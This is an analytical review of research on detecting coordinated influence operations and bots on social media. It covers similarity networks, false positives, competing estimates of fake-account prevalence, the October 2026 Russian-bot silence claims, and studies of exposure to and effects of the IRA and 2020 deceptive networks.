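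In practice, operation accounts are much rarer than in this test. Suppose 500 out of 100,000 accounts in a debate belong to an operation. The rule would catch about 400 of them and wrongly flag about 995 genuine users, so fewer than three in ten flagged accounts would belong to the operation. The real share could be even lower, because an account in a larger debate has more chances to match a stranger.

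If Twitter also used co-tweeting to find the accounts in its archive, the rule would partly reproduce Twitter's own method. Schoch and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results. Twitter released its Iranian accounts in batches several months apart, even though accounts in different batches had co-tweeted with one another. The team had already concluded in The Washington Post's *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter* (2019) that Twitter did not seem to look for co-tweeting as they defined it. The problem does not arise for the South Korean accounts.

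The campaigns took place before language models made it easy to reword posts. An operator can now have every account make the same point in different words, which a search for identical tweets would miss. Rewording would not hide accounts that repeatedly retweet the same posts at the same moment.

### Combining several traces

Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, used 49 million tweets to test similarity networks on operations from six origins. They first pruned the networks with thresholds from earlier research, which kept only very strong links for most traces. Average AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.61 depending on the trace, while random guessing would score 0.5. Adjusting the thresholds raised the range only to 0.52 to 0.72. The original thresholds predictably missed many operation accounts, because earlier researchers had made them strict to avoid flagging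 genuine users.

Different operations also used different tactics. The table gives the percentage of each operation's accounts that appeared in each similarity network before any accounts were pruned.

| Trace | Egypt and UAE | Cuba | Iran | Russia | China | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast retweets | 11 | 71 | 22 | 34 | 12 | 61 |
| Same retweets | 76 | 94 | 62 | 59 | 58 | 85 |
| Same links | 89 | 44 | 61 | 94 | 77 | 91 |
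| Same hashtag sequences | 70 | 82 | 25 | 60 | 17 | 38 |
| Similar text | 81 | 73 | 64 | 90 | 32 | 77 |
| Any of the five | 96 | 97 | 87 | 97 | 84 | 96 |

A search for shared URLs would work well against the Russian accounts but miss more than half of the Cuban ones. Luceri and colleagues therefore merged the five networks, linking two accounts if any of the five traces linked them. They also kept accounts with high eigenvector centrality instead of keeping the strongest links. An account scores high on this measure if it is linked to many others that are themselves well connected. This can catch ten accounts that are all moderately similar to one another, even if no pair would pass a strict similarity threshold. The average AUC rose to 0.83.

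Adding a random forest trained on each account's position in the merged network brought precision to 0.96. With all the operations combined in a single network, precision was 0.95 and recall was 0.70.

The way the researchers collected the data probably explains part of these results. They had every tweet by the operation accounts but at most 100 from each comparison user. For China, they had about 2,700 tweets per operation account and 46 per comparison user. An account with 2,700 tweets has far more chances to resemble others, so some of its centrality may reflect the amount of data available. Schoch and colleagues avoided this problem by matching accounts on how often they posted. Luceri and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the comparison users' activity could affect the networks, and that nobody outside Twitter knows how the company chose the accounts it labelled.

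Merging networks also helps operators hide. Iannucci and colleagues point out that an account can perform many irrelevant actions that link it to random users, which makes its real partners harder to pick out. They keep a separate layer for each kind of action and combine the evidence afterwards. Within a layer, an item with n sharers adds 1/(n − 1) to the link between any two of them. In the earlier example, the two rare posts would add 0.5 to the link between A and B, and the popular post would add only 0.002 to the link between A and C. They also reduce the weight as the time between the two accounts' actions grows, so researchers don't need to choose a fixed limit such as one minute. They report that this model outperformed earlier methods on labelled datasets.

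### When operations are rare

Most tests make detection easier than it would be in practice, because operation accounts make up a large share of the test data. Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024), at Clemson University, chose four topics on which they knew operations had been active, and even there operation accounts made up far less than 1 percent of the total. Their method, published as *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2025), is for an analyst who has many posts about one topic but not each account's full history or list of followers.

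The method combines two kinds of evidence. "Flags" are weak signs of inauthenticity, such as a recent creation date or repetitive posts. "Narratives" are particular claims or positions within the topic. Many genuine users will have any given flag, and many will promote any given narrative, but members of an operation are more likely to have both in common. The model assigns accounts to one large cluster of ordinary users or to a few small, potentially coordinated clusters. It uses Bayes' theorem:

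probability that an account belongs to a cluster ∝ (how common its flags and narratives are in that cluster) × (the cluster's share of all accounts)

Suppose an operation runs one account in 1,000. A flag that is six times as common in the operation as among other users raises an account's probability of belonging to it from 0.1 percent to only 0.6 percent. A narrative that is 50 times as common raises it to about 5 percent by itself. An account with both has a probability of about 23 percent, provided that the flag and the narrative occur independently within each group. Most accounts with both would still be outside the operation, but the analyst would have a much shorter list to check. The real model estimates these ratios from the data.

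Smith and colleagues tested the model on five operations from three countries. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The model's area was 1.3 to 4.8 times as large as when they used only flags or only narratives, and close to that of a detector trained on labelled accounts. The published version also reports much better results than two earlier methods that need no labels. The model's area was 76 to 580 times that of a naive baseline, but a large multiple of a very small baseline can still be a low score. If one account in 1,000 belongs to an operation, random guessing has an area of about 0.001, so a detector 100 times better would reach only 0.1.

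### Adapting the method to TikTok

Nearly all of this research concerns Twitter, where people often repost one another's messages. Reposts are much rarer on TikTok, and most of the content is speech and video. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2026) built similarity networks from 1.35 million videos about the 2024 US presidential election, linking accounts that posted at the same times, repeated similar passages of speech or reused the same footage. They found accounts that amplified political messages in a coordinated way, some with AI-generated voiceovers or with split-screen videos in the same format.

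Other TikTok features were poor evidence of coordination. A "Duet" places a user's video beside someone else's, and a "Stitch" puts it after a clip from the other video. Many accounts that did this with the same video looked coordinated in a network, but they were often users reacting to a popular creator. Video replies to comments had the same problem.

Speech was harder to use than text. In an earlier analysis of 793,000 videos, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) found that similar transcripts did not reveal suspicious clusters, but the published study uses repeated speech segments as one of its signals. The researchers judged the signals by examining the clusters rather than testing them against a list of known operations, so nobody can calculate recall or a false positive rate from their results. They also reported in 2025 that TikTok had removed only a small fraction of the suspicious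 accounts. They see this as weak enforcement, but TikTok may have had private data showing that some accounts were genuine.

### When real people act in unison

Genuine users often behave like a coordinated network. Fans promote a new album on the same evening, and a news event can lead thousands of strangers to share one article within minutes. Pacheco and colleagues note that "share" buttons on news websites produce identical posts from people who have never met. They say their method doesn't establish whether coordination is authentic or what its purpose is. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) study tweets from the 2019 UK election. They describe the most similar accounts only as "coordinated", because the data can't show whether the accounts were authentic.

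A single cluster can also contain both operators and sincere supporters. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) cites research by Starbird and Wilson on activists who spread a state operation's stories without knowing where they came from. Such activists may share the same rare articles as the operators and give the same reasons for sharing them.

In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) measured how much organised but legitimate groups complicate detection. They collected data on ten operations from Twitter's archive and on four other communities: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academics and a random set of users. They built networks for each day or week from six kinds of coordination, such as shared hashtags and links. They then trained a random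 forest to classify a whole community's activity as an operation or not.

The classifier's F1 score was 0.98 on communities whose earlier activity it had seen. On operations and communities that were new to it, its best F1 score was 0.71, with 88 percent recall but only 60 percent precision. In a version of the test with fewer operations to learn from and nine legitimate communities for every operation, still far fewer than in real debates, the weekly F1 score fell to 0.40 and precision to 28 percent.

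The classifier often mistook Congress for an influence operation when many members tweeted about the same event, such as the 2019 State of the Union address or the president's declaration of a national emergency that February. It made the same mistake with the UK Parliament on Remembrance Sunday. But these events accounted for only three of the ten days with the most frequent errors. On the other seven, the communities coordinated relatively little, which suggests that the classifier also struggled when it had little evidence.

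Schoch and colleagues object that accounts in influence operations pose as ordinary citizens, not as legislators, whose staff may run their accounts. That is fair if the goal is to tell fake citizens from real ones. But a platform that scans all political activity will also encounter legislators and parties, so the false alarms in Vargas and colleagues' test are relevant to how a detector would work in practice.

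Schoch and colleagues also tested a genuine grassroots campaign, in which German users encouraged one another to get vaccinated against COVID-19 under the hashtag #allesindenArm. Its participants co-tweeted and co-retweeted about as little as random users. This supports the idea that volunteers respond to one another over time, while paid agents copy and paste. But these participants wrote personal messages, and an activist group whose members all post the same text at a set time would look much more like an influence operation.

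Pacheco and colleagues proposed using null models to rule out chance, but left this for future work. A researcher would randomly shuffle which accounts shared which posts, recalculate the similarities, and repeat this many times to see how often a pair looked as similar as it did in the real data. If everyone acted independently, two particular accounts would both share a post with 500 sharers about one time in four, but a post with five sharers only about one time in 50,000. This would help remove accidental matches, but it would not clear the choir members, because they don't act independently either. A better test for that is to compare suspects with real users who share their interests, as Schoch and colleagues did with hashtags.

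Evidence about identity can help to distinguish genuine users who agree with each other from accounts run by a troll factory. Accounts that swap handles, have nearly identical usernames or were all created in the same week are more suspicious than accounts that merely agree. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that genuine accounts can share any of these traits, so they look for identity and content evidence together. Facebook has treated authenticity and coordination as separate questions since 2021, when it introduced a category called "coordinated social harm" for networks of mostly authentic users who organise to break its rules.

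The remaining cases need human review, especially because a real activist can lose their account by mistake. Reviewers can compare biographies, photographs and posting histories across a cluster, which gives them more evidence than a single profile would. But public data often shows only that accounts copied one another. In South Korea, prosecutors needed emails from an agent's computers to show who was running the accounts.

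## Estimates of how many accounts are fake

Published estimates of the share of bots or fake accounts on social media range from under 5 percent to more than 40 percent. The estimates cover different groups of accounts and define fakes differently, and some count posts instead of accounts. People who quote them often treat them as competing answers to the same question.

### A percentage of what?

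Suppose 1,000 accounts are active on a small platform one day. Of these, 600 belong to people who only read, 380 to people who post twice, and 20 are bots that post 40 times each. On average, 100 users see each post by a person and 10 see each post by a bot.

| Measure | Bots | Total | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active accounts | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Accounts that posted | 20 | 400 | 5% |
| Posts | 800 | 1,560 | 51% |
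| Views of posts | 8,000 | 84,000 | 10% |

All four percentages are correct. Advertisers pay to reach people, so they care most about active accounts. Researchers who collect tweets can calculate the share of posts and the share of accounts that post, but they can't see the people who only read. The share of views is a better measure of possible influence than the other three, but outsiders seldom have the data to calculate it.

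### Bots in Twitter debates

Bessi and Ferrara (2016), in *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, estimated that bots were nearly 15 percent of the accounts tweeting about the election and wrote about 19 percent of the tweets. Between 16 September and 21 October 2016 they collected 20.7 million tweets from about 2.8 million users by searching for hashtags and keywords about the candidates and debates. Twitter's limits on data requests kept them from scoring every user, so they ran Botometer on the 50,000 most active. Of these, 7,183 (14.4 percent) scored above 0.5. They applied that share to all 2.8 million users and estimated that about 400,000 were bots.

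That last step is doubtful because the scored accounts were the busiest 2 percent, and constant posting is one of the things that raises a Botometer score. The remaining users had posted about three tweets each, and bots may have been much rarer among them. The figure for tweets is more reliable because the 50,000 scored accounts had written about 60 percent of the total. If Botometer was right about the 7,183 accounts, they wrote 11 percent of all the tweets collected.

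Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, used Botometer to score about 14 million English-language accounts, without limiting them to a single topic. Each account had posted at least 200 tweets in total and at least 90 in three months from October 2015, which excluded most casual users. They estimated that 9 percent of the accounts were bots when they trained Botometer only on older bots that had contacted decoy accounts, and as much as 15 percent when they used accounts that they and four volunteers had recently labelled by eye.

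Not all of these bots were deceptive. One group used apps to post links to news or to copy activity from YouTube and Instagram. Some of these accounts may have belonged to real people who had stopped using Twitter but whose apps kept posting. Varol and colleagues still consider 15 percent conservative, because the most sophisticated bots could have fooled the people who labelled the accounts.

A more recent and much larger study found a higher share of bots. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, ran the BotHunter detector on about 200 million Twitter users from seven collections of tweets, on subjects including the coronavirus, elections and two superhero films. On average, the detector classified about 20 percent of the users in a collection as bots, with a high of 43 percent for the 2020 US election. Their definition of a bot covers any automated account that creates,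 distributes or collects content or forms or breaks relationships, whatever its purpose, so it includes an account that posted public health information about the coronavirus.

Ng and Carley suggest using 20 percent as a baseline and treating a higher share as a sign that bot operators have taken an interest in a topic. But people who tweet about an election may post more often, retweet more and use more hashtags than people who tweet about a film, and a detector could mistake those habits for automation. Researchers would need to check a sample of the flagged accounts by hand for each topic to tell how much of the jump to 43 percent is due to bots. Ng and Carley also note that their average matches Elon Musk's estimate of 20 percent, but that is weak support because Musk made the claim in a business dispute.

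Averaging the studies doesn't give a reliable figure for all of Twitter. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (Ferrara, 2022) lists estimates from seven studies, including 18 percent of the accounts that discussed leaked emails from Emmanuel Macron's 2017 campaign and 21.1 percent of those that discussed the 2018 US midterms. It concludes that about 12.5 percent of all Twitter accounts engage in some kind of spam, give or take 2 points, and calls the estimates "reliable and robust". But three of the four estimates of the share of accounts come from political arguments, which are a poor guide to Twitter as a whole, and a simple average of the four is about 16 percent, not 12.5. Ferrara also worked on at least five of the seven studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

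The survey also lists Pew Research Center's finding that suspected bots posted 66 percent of tweeted links to popular websites. This is a share of links, not accounts, and a few very active accounts posted many of them. The 500 most active suspected bots posted 22 percent of the links to popular news sites, compared with 6 percent for the 500 most active humans.

Milzner, Thiele and Gong (2025) reviewed 83 studies of coordinated manipulation in *Just the tip of the iceberg?* and found that researchers had concentrated on elections, state-backed operators and text on Twitter. Other platforms and less prominent subjects have received much less attention.

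### Twitter against Musk

Twitter's own estimates were lower. In 2014 it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that bots made up between 5 and 8.5 percent of its users, according to Varol and colleagues. By 2022 it put false or spam accounts at under 5 percent of its "monetizable daily active users", meaning accounts that logged in and used the site on a given day. These averaged 237.8 million in the second quarter of 2022, so 5 percent would be just under 12 million. Twitter warned in its 2022 filing that the true number "could be higher than we have estimated".

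Varol (2022), in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?*, describes how this figure became part of a takeover fight. Musk announced a 9.2 percent stake in Twitter on 4 April 2022, then offered to buy the company for $54.20 a share. He later claimed Twitter's reports about bots were misleading and refused to complete the purchase. He did complete it on 27 October, which ended the dispute without settling who was right about the bots. As Hays and colleagues point out, platforms may have an incentive to misrepresent how common bots are, and Musk was looking for a way out of the deal.

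Varol then showed that estimates from the same data could vary widely. The study applied BotometerLite, a detector that needs only an account's profile, to archived samples of the public tweet stream. Among accounts that still existed, 8.6 percent looked like bots. But 11.3 percent of the accounts in the data had disappeared in the previous year, and Twitter had presumably suspended many of them for being bots. Counting every deleted account as a bot raised the estimate to about 20 percent, which is probably too high because people also delete their own accounts. Scoring all the profiles as they looked when the accounts tweeted gave 16.5 percent.

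Even 16.5 percent doesn't contradict Twitter's estimate, because few people who only read appear in the tweet stream. Suppose 30 percent of daily users post, 16.5 percent of those are bots, and everyone who only reads is human. Bots would then make up 4.95 percent of daily users. The two definitions also differ, since BotometerLite classifies useful automated accounts as bots, though they aren't necessarily spam.

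This makes Twitter's figure plausible but doesn't confirm it. Some fake followers never post, so researchers can't find them by collecting tweets. Similarweb, a web analytics company, instead used data from a panel of web and app users and concluded that bots were not a large share of Twitter's monetisable users. However, data from volunteers can't show much about accounts outside the panel.

Musk's figure of 20 percent matches Varol's result only if every deleted account was a bot. The figure could still be right for a different population, such as the accounts that reply to Musk, who had an unusually large and active audience.

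Yang and Menczer (2022) argued during the dispute that even an exact figure would do little to solve the problems people blame on bots. They had found that verified, high-profile accounts openly spread false claims about COVID-19 on Twitter and Facebook.

### Facebook's figures

Meta (2026), in a report on its work in the EU, estimated that fake accounts made up about 4 percent of Facebook's worldwide daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5 percent in the fourth. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, fake accounts include those created to break its rules and personal profiles that represent a business, an organisation or a pet. These categories do not depend on automation, and the first would include the accounts of Internet Research Agency trolls.

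The company also reports how many fake accounts it acts against, and these numbers are far larger, at 692 million in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. PPC Land, an advertising news site, gives a total of 3.5 billion for the year, equal to 43 percent of the world's population. That comparison is not very informative. If a spammer creates 1,000 accounts every day and Facebook deletes them within minutes, the annual total rises by 365,000, although hardly any of those accounts are active when a real person is looking. Meta doesn't include the sign-up attempts it blocks, so the total also depends on whether it stops a fake account just before or just after registration. Other removal counts, such as X's 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, are weak measures of prevalence for the same reasons.

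Social Media Today notes that many users doubt Meta's estimate because they come across so many fake profiles. Their experience is compatible with a figure of 4 or 5 percent. Fake accounts send friend requests and comment on strangers' posts to reach an audience, so users will encounter them disproportionately often relative to their share of accounts. But outsiders can't check the estimate, since they don't have Meta's sample or the private data behind its judgements.

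Changes in the estimates over time may also reflect changes in how they are made. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better training for the reviewers who label the company's samples. Meta also said that later reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure how common violating content is. If it uses such tools for fake accounts as well, its new figures may not be comparable with the old ones.

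### From flagged accounts to an estimate

Most academic estimates are the share of accounts that a detector flagged. When bots are rare, that share can be badly wrong even if the detector is good.

Suppose 1 percent of a million accounts are bots, and a detector has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 bots and 49,500 of the 990,000 human accounts, for a total of 58,500. Its precision is about 15 percent, since only 9,000 of the flagged accounts are bots. A researcher who reports the flagged share as the bot share would estimate that 5.85 percent of the accounts are bots, nearly six times the true figure.

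A researcher who knows both error rates can correct for them. The flagged accounts consist of the bots that the detector caught and the people it got wrong:

flagged share = recall × bot share + false positive rate × (1 − bot share)

Solving for the bot share gives:

bot share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, the correct 1 percent. Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect test.

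This calculation requires a very precise false positive rate. If the researcher believes the rate is 4 percent, the same 58,500 flags give (0.0585 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04), or 2.2 percent. At 6 percent, the estimate is about −0.2 percent, which is impossible. Measuring a 5 percent rate to within one percentage point takes a random sample of about 1,800 accounts known to be genuine, and the estimate could still be more than double the true share.

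Researchers rarely have such a sample, so they usually take a detector's error rates from labelled datasets. Hays and colleagues found that these rates are a poor guide to how the detector performs on other accounts.

Varol and colleagues estimated in 2017 that between 9 and 15 percent of active accounts were bots. On their labelled accounts, Botometer had a false positive rate of 15 percent and a recall of 89 percent. At that false positive rate, it would have flagged 15 percent of the 14 million accounts in the study even if none had been bots. The real rate was probably lower, because the team chose accounts for labelling evenly from across the range of scores, which produced many more borderline cases than a random sample would. When they weighted the results to reflect the full population, their original model agreed with the human labels 86 percent of the time. But if 9 to 15 percent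 of accounts were bots, a program that labelled every account human would be right 85 to 91 percent of the time. The study is good evidence that many active accounts behaved like the bots in the training data, but much weaker evidence that 9 to 15 percent of accounts were bots.

A better approach is to check random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged accounts. In the example, a researcher might check 200 of the 58,500 flagged accounts and find 31 bots. Allowing for chance, this suggests that the flagged accounts include between 6,500 and 12,400 bots. The researcher might then check 1,000 of the 941,500 unflagged accounts and find none, so they probably include no more than about 2,800 bots. Together, the two samples put the bot share between roughly 0.7 and 1.5 percent, without any assumption about the detector's error rates. The method assumes that the researcher can recognise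 a bot. If the researcher wrongly labelled one in 100 of the unflagged accounts as bots, the estimate would roughly double.

### Did Russian bots go silent in October 2026?

An outage could in principle provide an estimate without a bot detector. If a data centre running a large set of bots failed, the bots would all stop at once, and the drop in posts would show how much they had been posting. In October 2026 many people believed they had seen this happen.

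Between 7 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. Within a day of the third strike, X users claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of Donald Trump, the German party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) and the British party Reform UK. *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (DiResta, 2026) lists Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, among those who boosted the theory. Much of the apparent confirmation came from users who felt social media had become more pleasant.

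Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* traces the claim to a real chart from Cloudflare Radar, a public dashboard of internet traffic. Automated traffic from Yandex's network had fallen to 0.4 percent of its recent peak on 11 October. But most of that traffic comes from Yandex's web crawler, which indexes pages for its search engine, and the chart doesn't count social media accounts. One version, viewed 674,000 times, put Reform UK's logo next to the chart with the claim that the party's traffic had collapsed, although the chart contained no data about Reform UK.

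Graphika then checked the communities themselves. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in its AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4 percent fewer than the 42,040 that 1,037 accounts had published a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 percent. None of the communities named in the viral posts had lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking spaces. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, had shared a chart in which AfD activity fell by 30 percent and then 56 percent, but the chart listed no platform or source.

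Two other checks went against the claim. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, an analysis for the German research organisation CeMAS, found the viral charts misleading but said the strikes might still have consequences. Vivdych (2026), in *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*, reports that the disinformation monitor LetsData followed suspected bot networks directly and found that they kept posting in their usual weekly pattern. One was promoting a fake version of the Ukrainian news site Ukrinform.

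Graphika's figures are strong evidence against a collapse, but they can't show how many Russian-run accounts there were. If such accounts had written 3 percent of the AfD posts and then all stopped, the drop would have been indistinguishable from the normal variation between Sundays. Almond and colleagues could detect a fall on Russian holidays because they looked only at accounts that Twitter had already linked to the Internet Research Agency.

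## Exposure, attitudes and votes

Even an exact count of fake accounts wouldn't show how many people saw their posts, or whether the posts changed anyone's opinions or vote. Researchers use "exposure" to mean that a post appeared in someone's feed, whether or not that person read, liked or shared it. Platforms record exposure but rarely release the records, so outside researchers usually infer it from the accounts that people follow. Effects are harder to study, because people who see an operation's posts already differ from those who don't.

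### What the 2016 figures count

Reports on Russian activity around the 2016 election often cite the figures 126 million, 288 million and 1.4 million. Each measures something different, and one covers a different set of social media accounts from the other two.

| Figure | What it counts | Whose posts |
|---|---|---|
| 126 million | Facebook users who may have had at least one post in their feed | Internet Research Agency (IRA) |
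| 288 million | Views of tweets, including repeat views by the same person | Automated accounts that showed signs of a Russian link |
| 1.4 million | People whom Twitter notified that they had interacted with the accounts | IRA |

The Facebook figure of 126 million is an upper estimate of how many users received posts that 120 IRA Pages published between January 2015 and August 2017, according to PBS's *AP report Russia posts may have reached 126 million Facebook users*. About nine months of that period came after the election. Facebook estimated that it had served the posts directly to roughly 29 million people. The others may have received them because another user liked, shared or commented on them.

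Twitter's figure of 288 million tweet views covers 1 September to 15 November 2016. It could mean that 10 million people saw about 29 tweets each, or that a much larger number saw one or two. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) describes the figure as views of IRA content. But in the Senate testimony the paper cites, Twitter's acting general counsel, Sean Edgett, used it for views of tweets from automated accounts with signs of a link to Russia, which Twitter counted separately from the IRA's accounts.

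Eady and colleagues also treat 1.4 million as a number of likes, retweets and replies, but Twitter gave it as the approximate number of people it had notified. Someone who liked fifty IRA tweets would count once. The first 677,775 notices went to Americans who had followed an IRA account, or had liked or retweeted its tweets, during the election period. Twitter said the notices would not reach everyone who had seen the content.

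Eady and colleagues estimated that about 32 million Americans could have seen an IRA tweet on Twitter in the eight months before the election. About 51 million American adults, or 21 percent, used Twitter, and 63 percent of the American users in the study followed at least one account that had posted or retweeted an IRA tweet in that period. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets*, co-author Joshua Tucker explains why the number who could have seen a tweet differs from the number who did. Someone who follows ten accounts and logs in every day will see all their tweets, but someone who follows 10,000 and logs in once a month will see very few.

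### Who saw deceptive networks in 2020

Much better data exist for the 2020 election. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, April 2026) uses Meta's records of what appeared on users' screens. It counts a Facebook view whenever a post was visible for more than a quarter of a second, so a view does not necessarily mean that anyone read the post.

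The study covered 49 networks that Meta had removed and that targeted Americans between 26 June 2020 and 15 February 2021. Meta had removed 13 of them for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The other 36 were financially motivated, and usually posted about American politics to draw people to websites where the operators could make money from clicks. Many of the 36 were in the Balkans or South Asia. Politics and social issues made up 65 percent of the Facebook content from the first 13 networks and 32 percent from the other 36.

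About 37 million US Facebook users, or 15 percent of the adult accounts active in the period, saw something from at least one network. On Instagram the figure was 3 million, or 2 percent. Facebook counted about 250 million active adult users, roughly as many as the whole US voting-age population, so some people presumably had more than one account.

Three networks accounted for more than 70 percent of the people reached. Here are their audiences on Facebook, in millions:

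| Network | Saw a post directly from the network | Saw a post that an outside account had reshared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rally Forge (United States) | 1.3 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| A commercial network in Kosovo | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Another commercial network | 0.5 | 9.4 | 9.7 |

The first two columns add up to more than the total because some people saw posts both ways. Only Rally Forge, the marketing firm that Facebook banned in October 2020, had explicitly political aims, and it was working for paying clients. The Kosovo group had taken over a comedy Page and ran six fake accounts. It posted memes and links to websites that copied articles from Fox News.

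Most of the reach came from people outside the networks. About two million people, 5.67 percent of the Facebook users who saw network content, reshared some of it, and their friends and followers then saw the posts too. The number of accounts in an operation is therefore a poor guide to the size of its audience. Eight networks reached fewer than 1,000 people each on Facebook. PeaceData, a network that Meta linked to the IRA, reached about 15,500 people, while Rally Forge's posts reached about 860 times as many.

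On Instagram, though, where resharing works differently, one network reached 2.8 million people without relying on reshares. That was about 95 percent of everyone on the platform who saw any of this content.

Even for the people it reached, the networks' content was a small part of the political content they saw on Facebook. Appel and colleagues had individual viewing data for people who had agreed to take part in surveys. Among participants who saw any network content in the 41 days before the election, it averaged 0.3 percent of their political content views. At the 99th percentile, the share was 3 percent. The participants leaned more Democratic than the audience for most of these networks, so the average might have been higher among all users who saw the posts.

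Exposure was uneven, with 1 percent of active Facebook users accounting for 55 percent of the views there and 1 percent of active Instagram users accounting for 96 percent. The people who saw the content were generally older and more conservative than other Facebook users. They also spent more time on the site and saw more material from untrustworthy sources. These patterns held for both the commercial and the political networks, and for both direct and reshared posts.

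The figure of 37 million is probably too low. It excludes networks that Meta never found, some whose data it had not kept, and all comments, which were most of what Rally Forge's fake accounts wrote. Meta decided which accounts belonged to a network and gave the outside researchers little explanation of how. If it missed some of Rally Forge's accounts, some of the reshares that seem to come from ordinary users were the firm's own. Meta paid for the research and employed some of the authors, although the outside academics had final control over the paper and Meta had agreed not to require approval of the findings.

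### The problem of who sees the posts

Appel and colleagues also looked for effects of two commercial networks, the one in Kosovo and another in North Macedonia, which had reached enough survey participants to study. Participants who had seen the networks' posts were worse at telling true statements from false ones and clicked on more partisan news. But these differences could have existed before they saw any of the posts, so a simple comparison would be misleading.

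To allow for this, the researchers used entropy balancing, which gives some of the participants who had not seen the posts more weight than others so that the two groups match on average in age, political views, media habits and other traits measured beforehand. For example, if 60 percent of the people who saw the posts were over 45, compared with 40 percent of those who didn't, each person over 45 in the second group would count as one and a half people, and each younger person as two-thirds of one.

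Once the groups matched, most of the differences disappeared. Two of the twelve comparisons were still statistically significant. In one, people who had liked, shared or otherwise engaged with the North Macedonian network's posts had slightly more faith in the 2020 election's legitimacy than similar people who had not, the opposite of what critics of such networks might expect.

Appel and colleagues warn against treating these results as evidence of an effect or of no effect. Matching controls only for measured traits, and the team's checks showed that an unmeasured difference between the groups could easily have created or hidden an association of this size. The same problem affects the two best-known studies of Russian trolls.

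### Interactions with trolls in 2017

To assess the Russian Internet Research Agency's (IRA) impact on the political attitudes of American Twitter users, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) reused a survey from another project. Its 1,239 respondents were Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, and they answered questions in October 2017 and again in November. Twitter gave the researchers the unmasked identifiers of 4,256 IRA accounts, so they could check which respondents had interacted with one between the two rounds.

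They defined interaction broadly. Liking or retweeting a troll's tweet counted, but so did following a troll, or following someone who mentioned one. They then looked for changes in six outcomes:

- how warmly people felt towards the other party
- how they would feel about having its supporters as relatives, friends or colleagues
- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
- their answers to ten questions about political issues
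- how many political accounts they followed
- what share of those accounts belonged to their own side

None of the six measures changed detectably. Bail and colleagues suggest that the trolls mostly reached people whose views were already firm. The strongest predictor of interacting with a troll was following political accounts mainly from one's own side, followed by interest in politics and frequent use of Twitter. Among respondents who interacted with trolls, those interactions averaged only 0.1 percent of their likes, mentions and retweets.

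The study could have detected only large effects. After excluding people who had interacted with trolls before the first survey, Bail and colleagues had 44 people who interacted with one during the month and 1,106 who did not. A simple comparison of groups this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.43 standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary). On the 100-point scale for feelings about the other party, that would be an average shift of almost nine points in a month if the standard deviation of changes was 20 points. By comparison, a field experiment that Eady and colleagues cite found that targeted advertisements on political issues changed opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations.

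Another weakness was that the survey took place a year after the election, when Twitter had already suspended many of the trolls. About 300 IRA accounts were active on a typical day before the suspensions, but only about 100 were afterwards. Bail and colleagues therefore did a second analysis with data from February 2016 to April 2018, in which 213 people had interacted with a troll. They again found no effect, even for people with three or more interactions. This sample was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, but the only outcome available was how liberal or conservative people called themselves, which may change less readily than other attitudes.

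The study by Bail and colleagues is good evidence that a few interactions with trolls did not transform committed partisans. It can't rule out small effects, and it provides little evidence about the 2016 election, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Exposure before the 2016 vote

Eady and colleagues used surveys in which the polling firm YouGov questioned 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again in late October, then asked after the election how they had voted. The respondents had agreed to share their Twitter accounts. The researchers collected the tweets of everyone the respondents followed, about 1.2 billion, and searched them for posts from accounts that Twitter later attributed to the IRA or other foreign operations.

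As with the networks of 2020, most of the exposure was indirect. By election day, 75 to 80 percent of it came from retweets by other accounts. Counting these retweets is an important advantage over the study by Bail and colleagues, who could not do so because Twitter had deleted them along with the original tweets.

One percent of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of the exposures to IRA tweets, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many IRA tweets in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, respondents could have seen an average of about four IRA tweets a day (the median was zero), compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news organisations.

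These findings alone make a large effect on votes unlikely. Most of the tweets went to people who probably already supported Donald Trump and who saw far more about politics from other sources.

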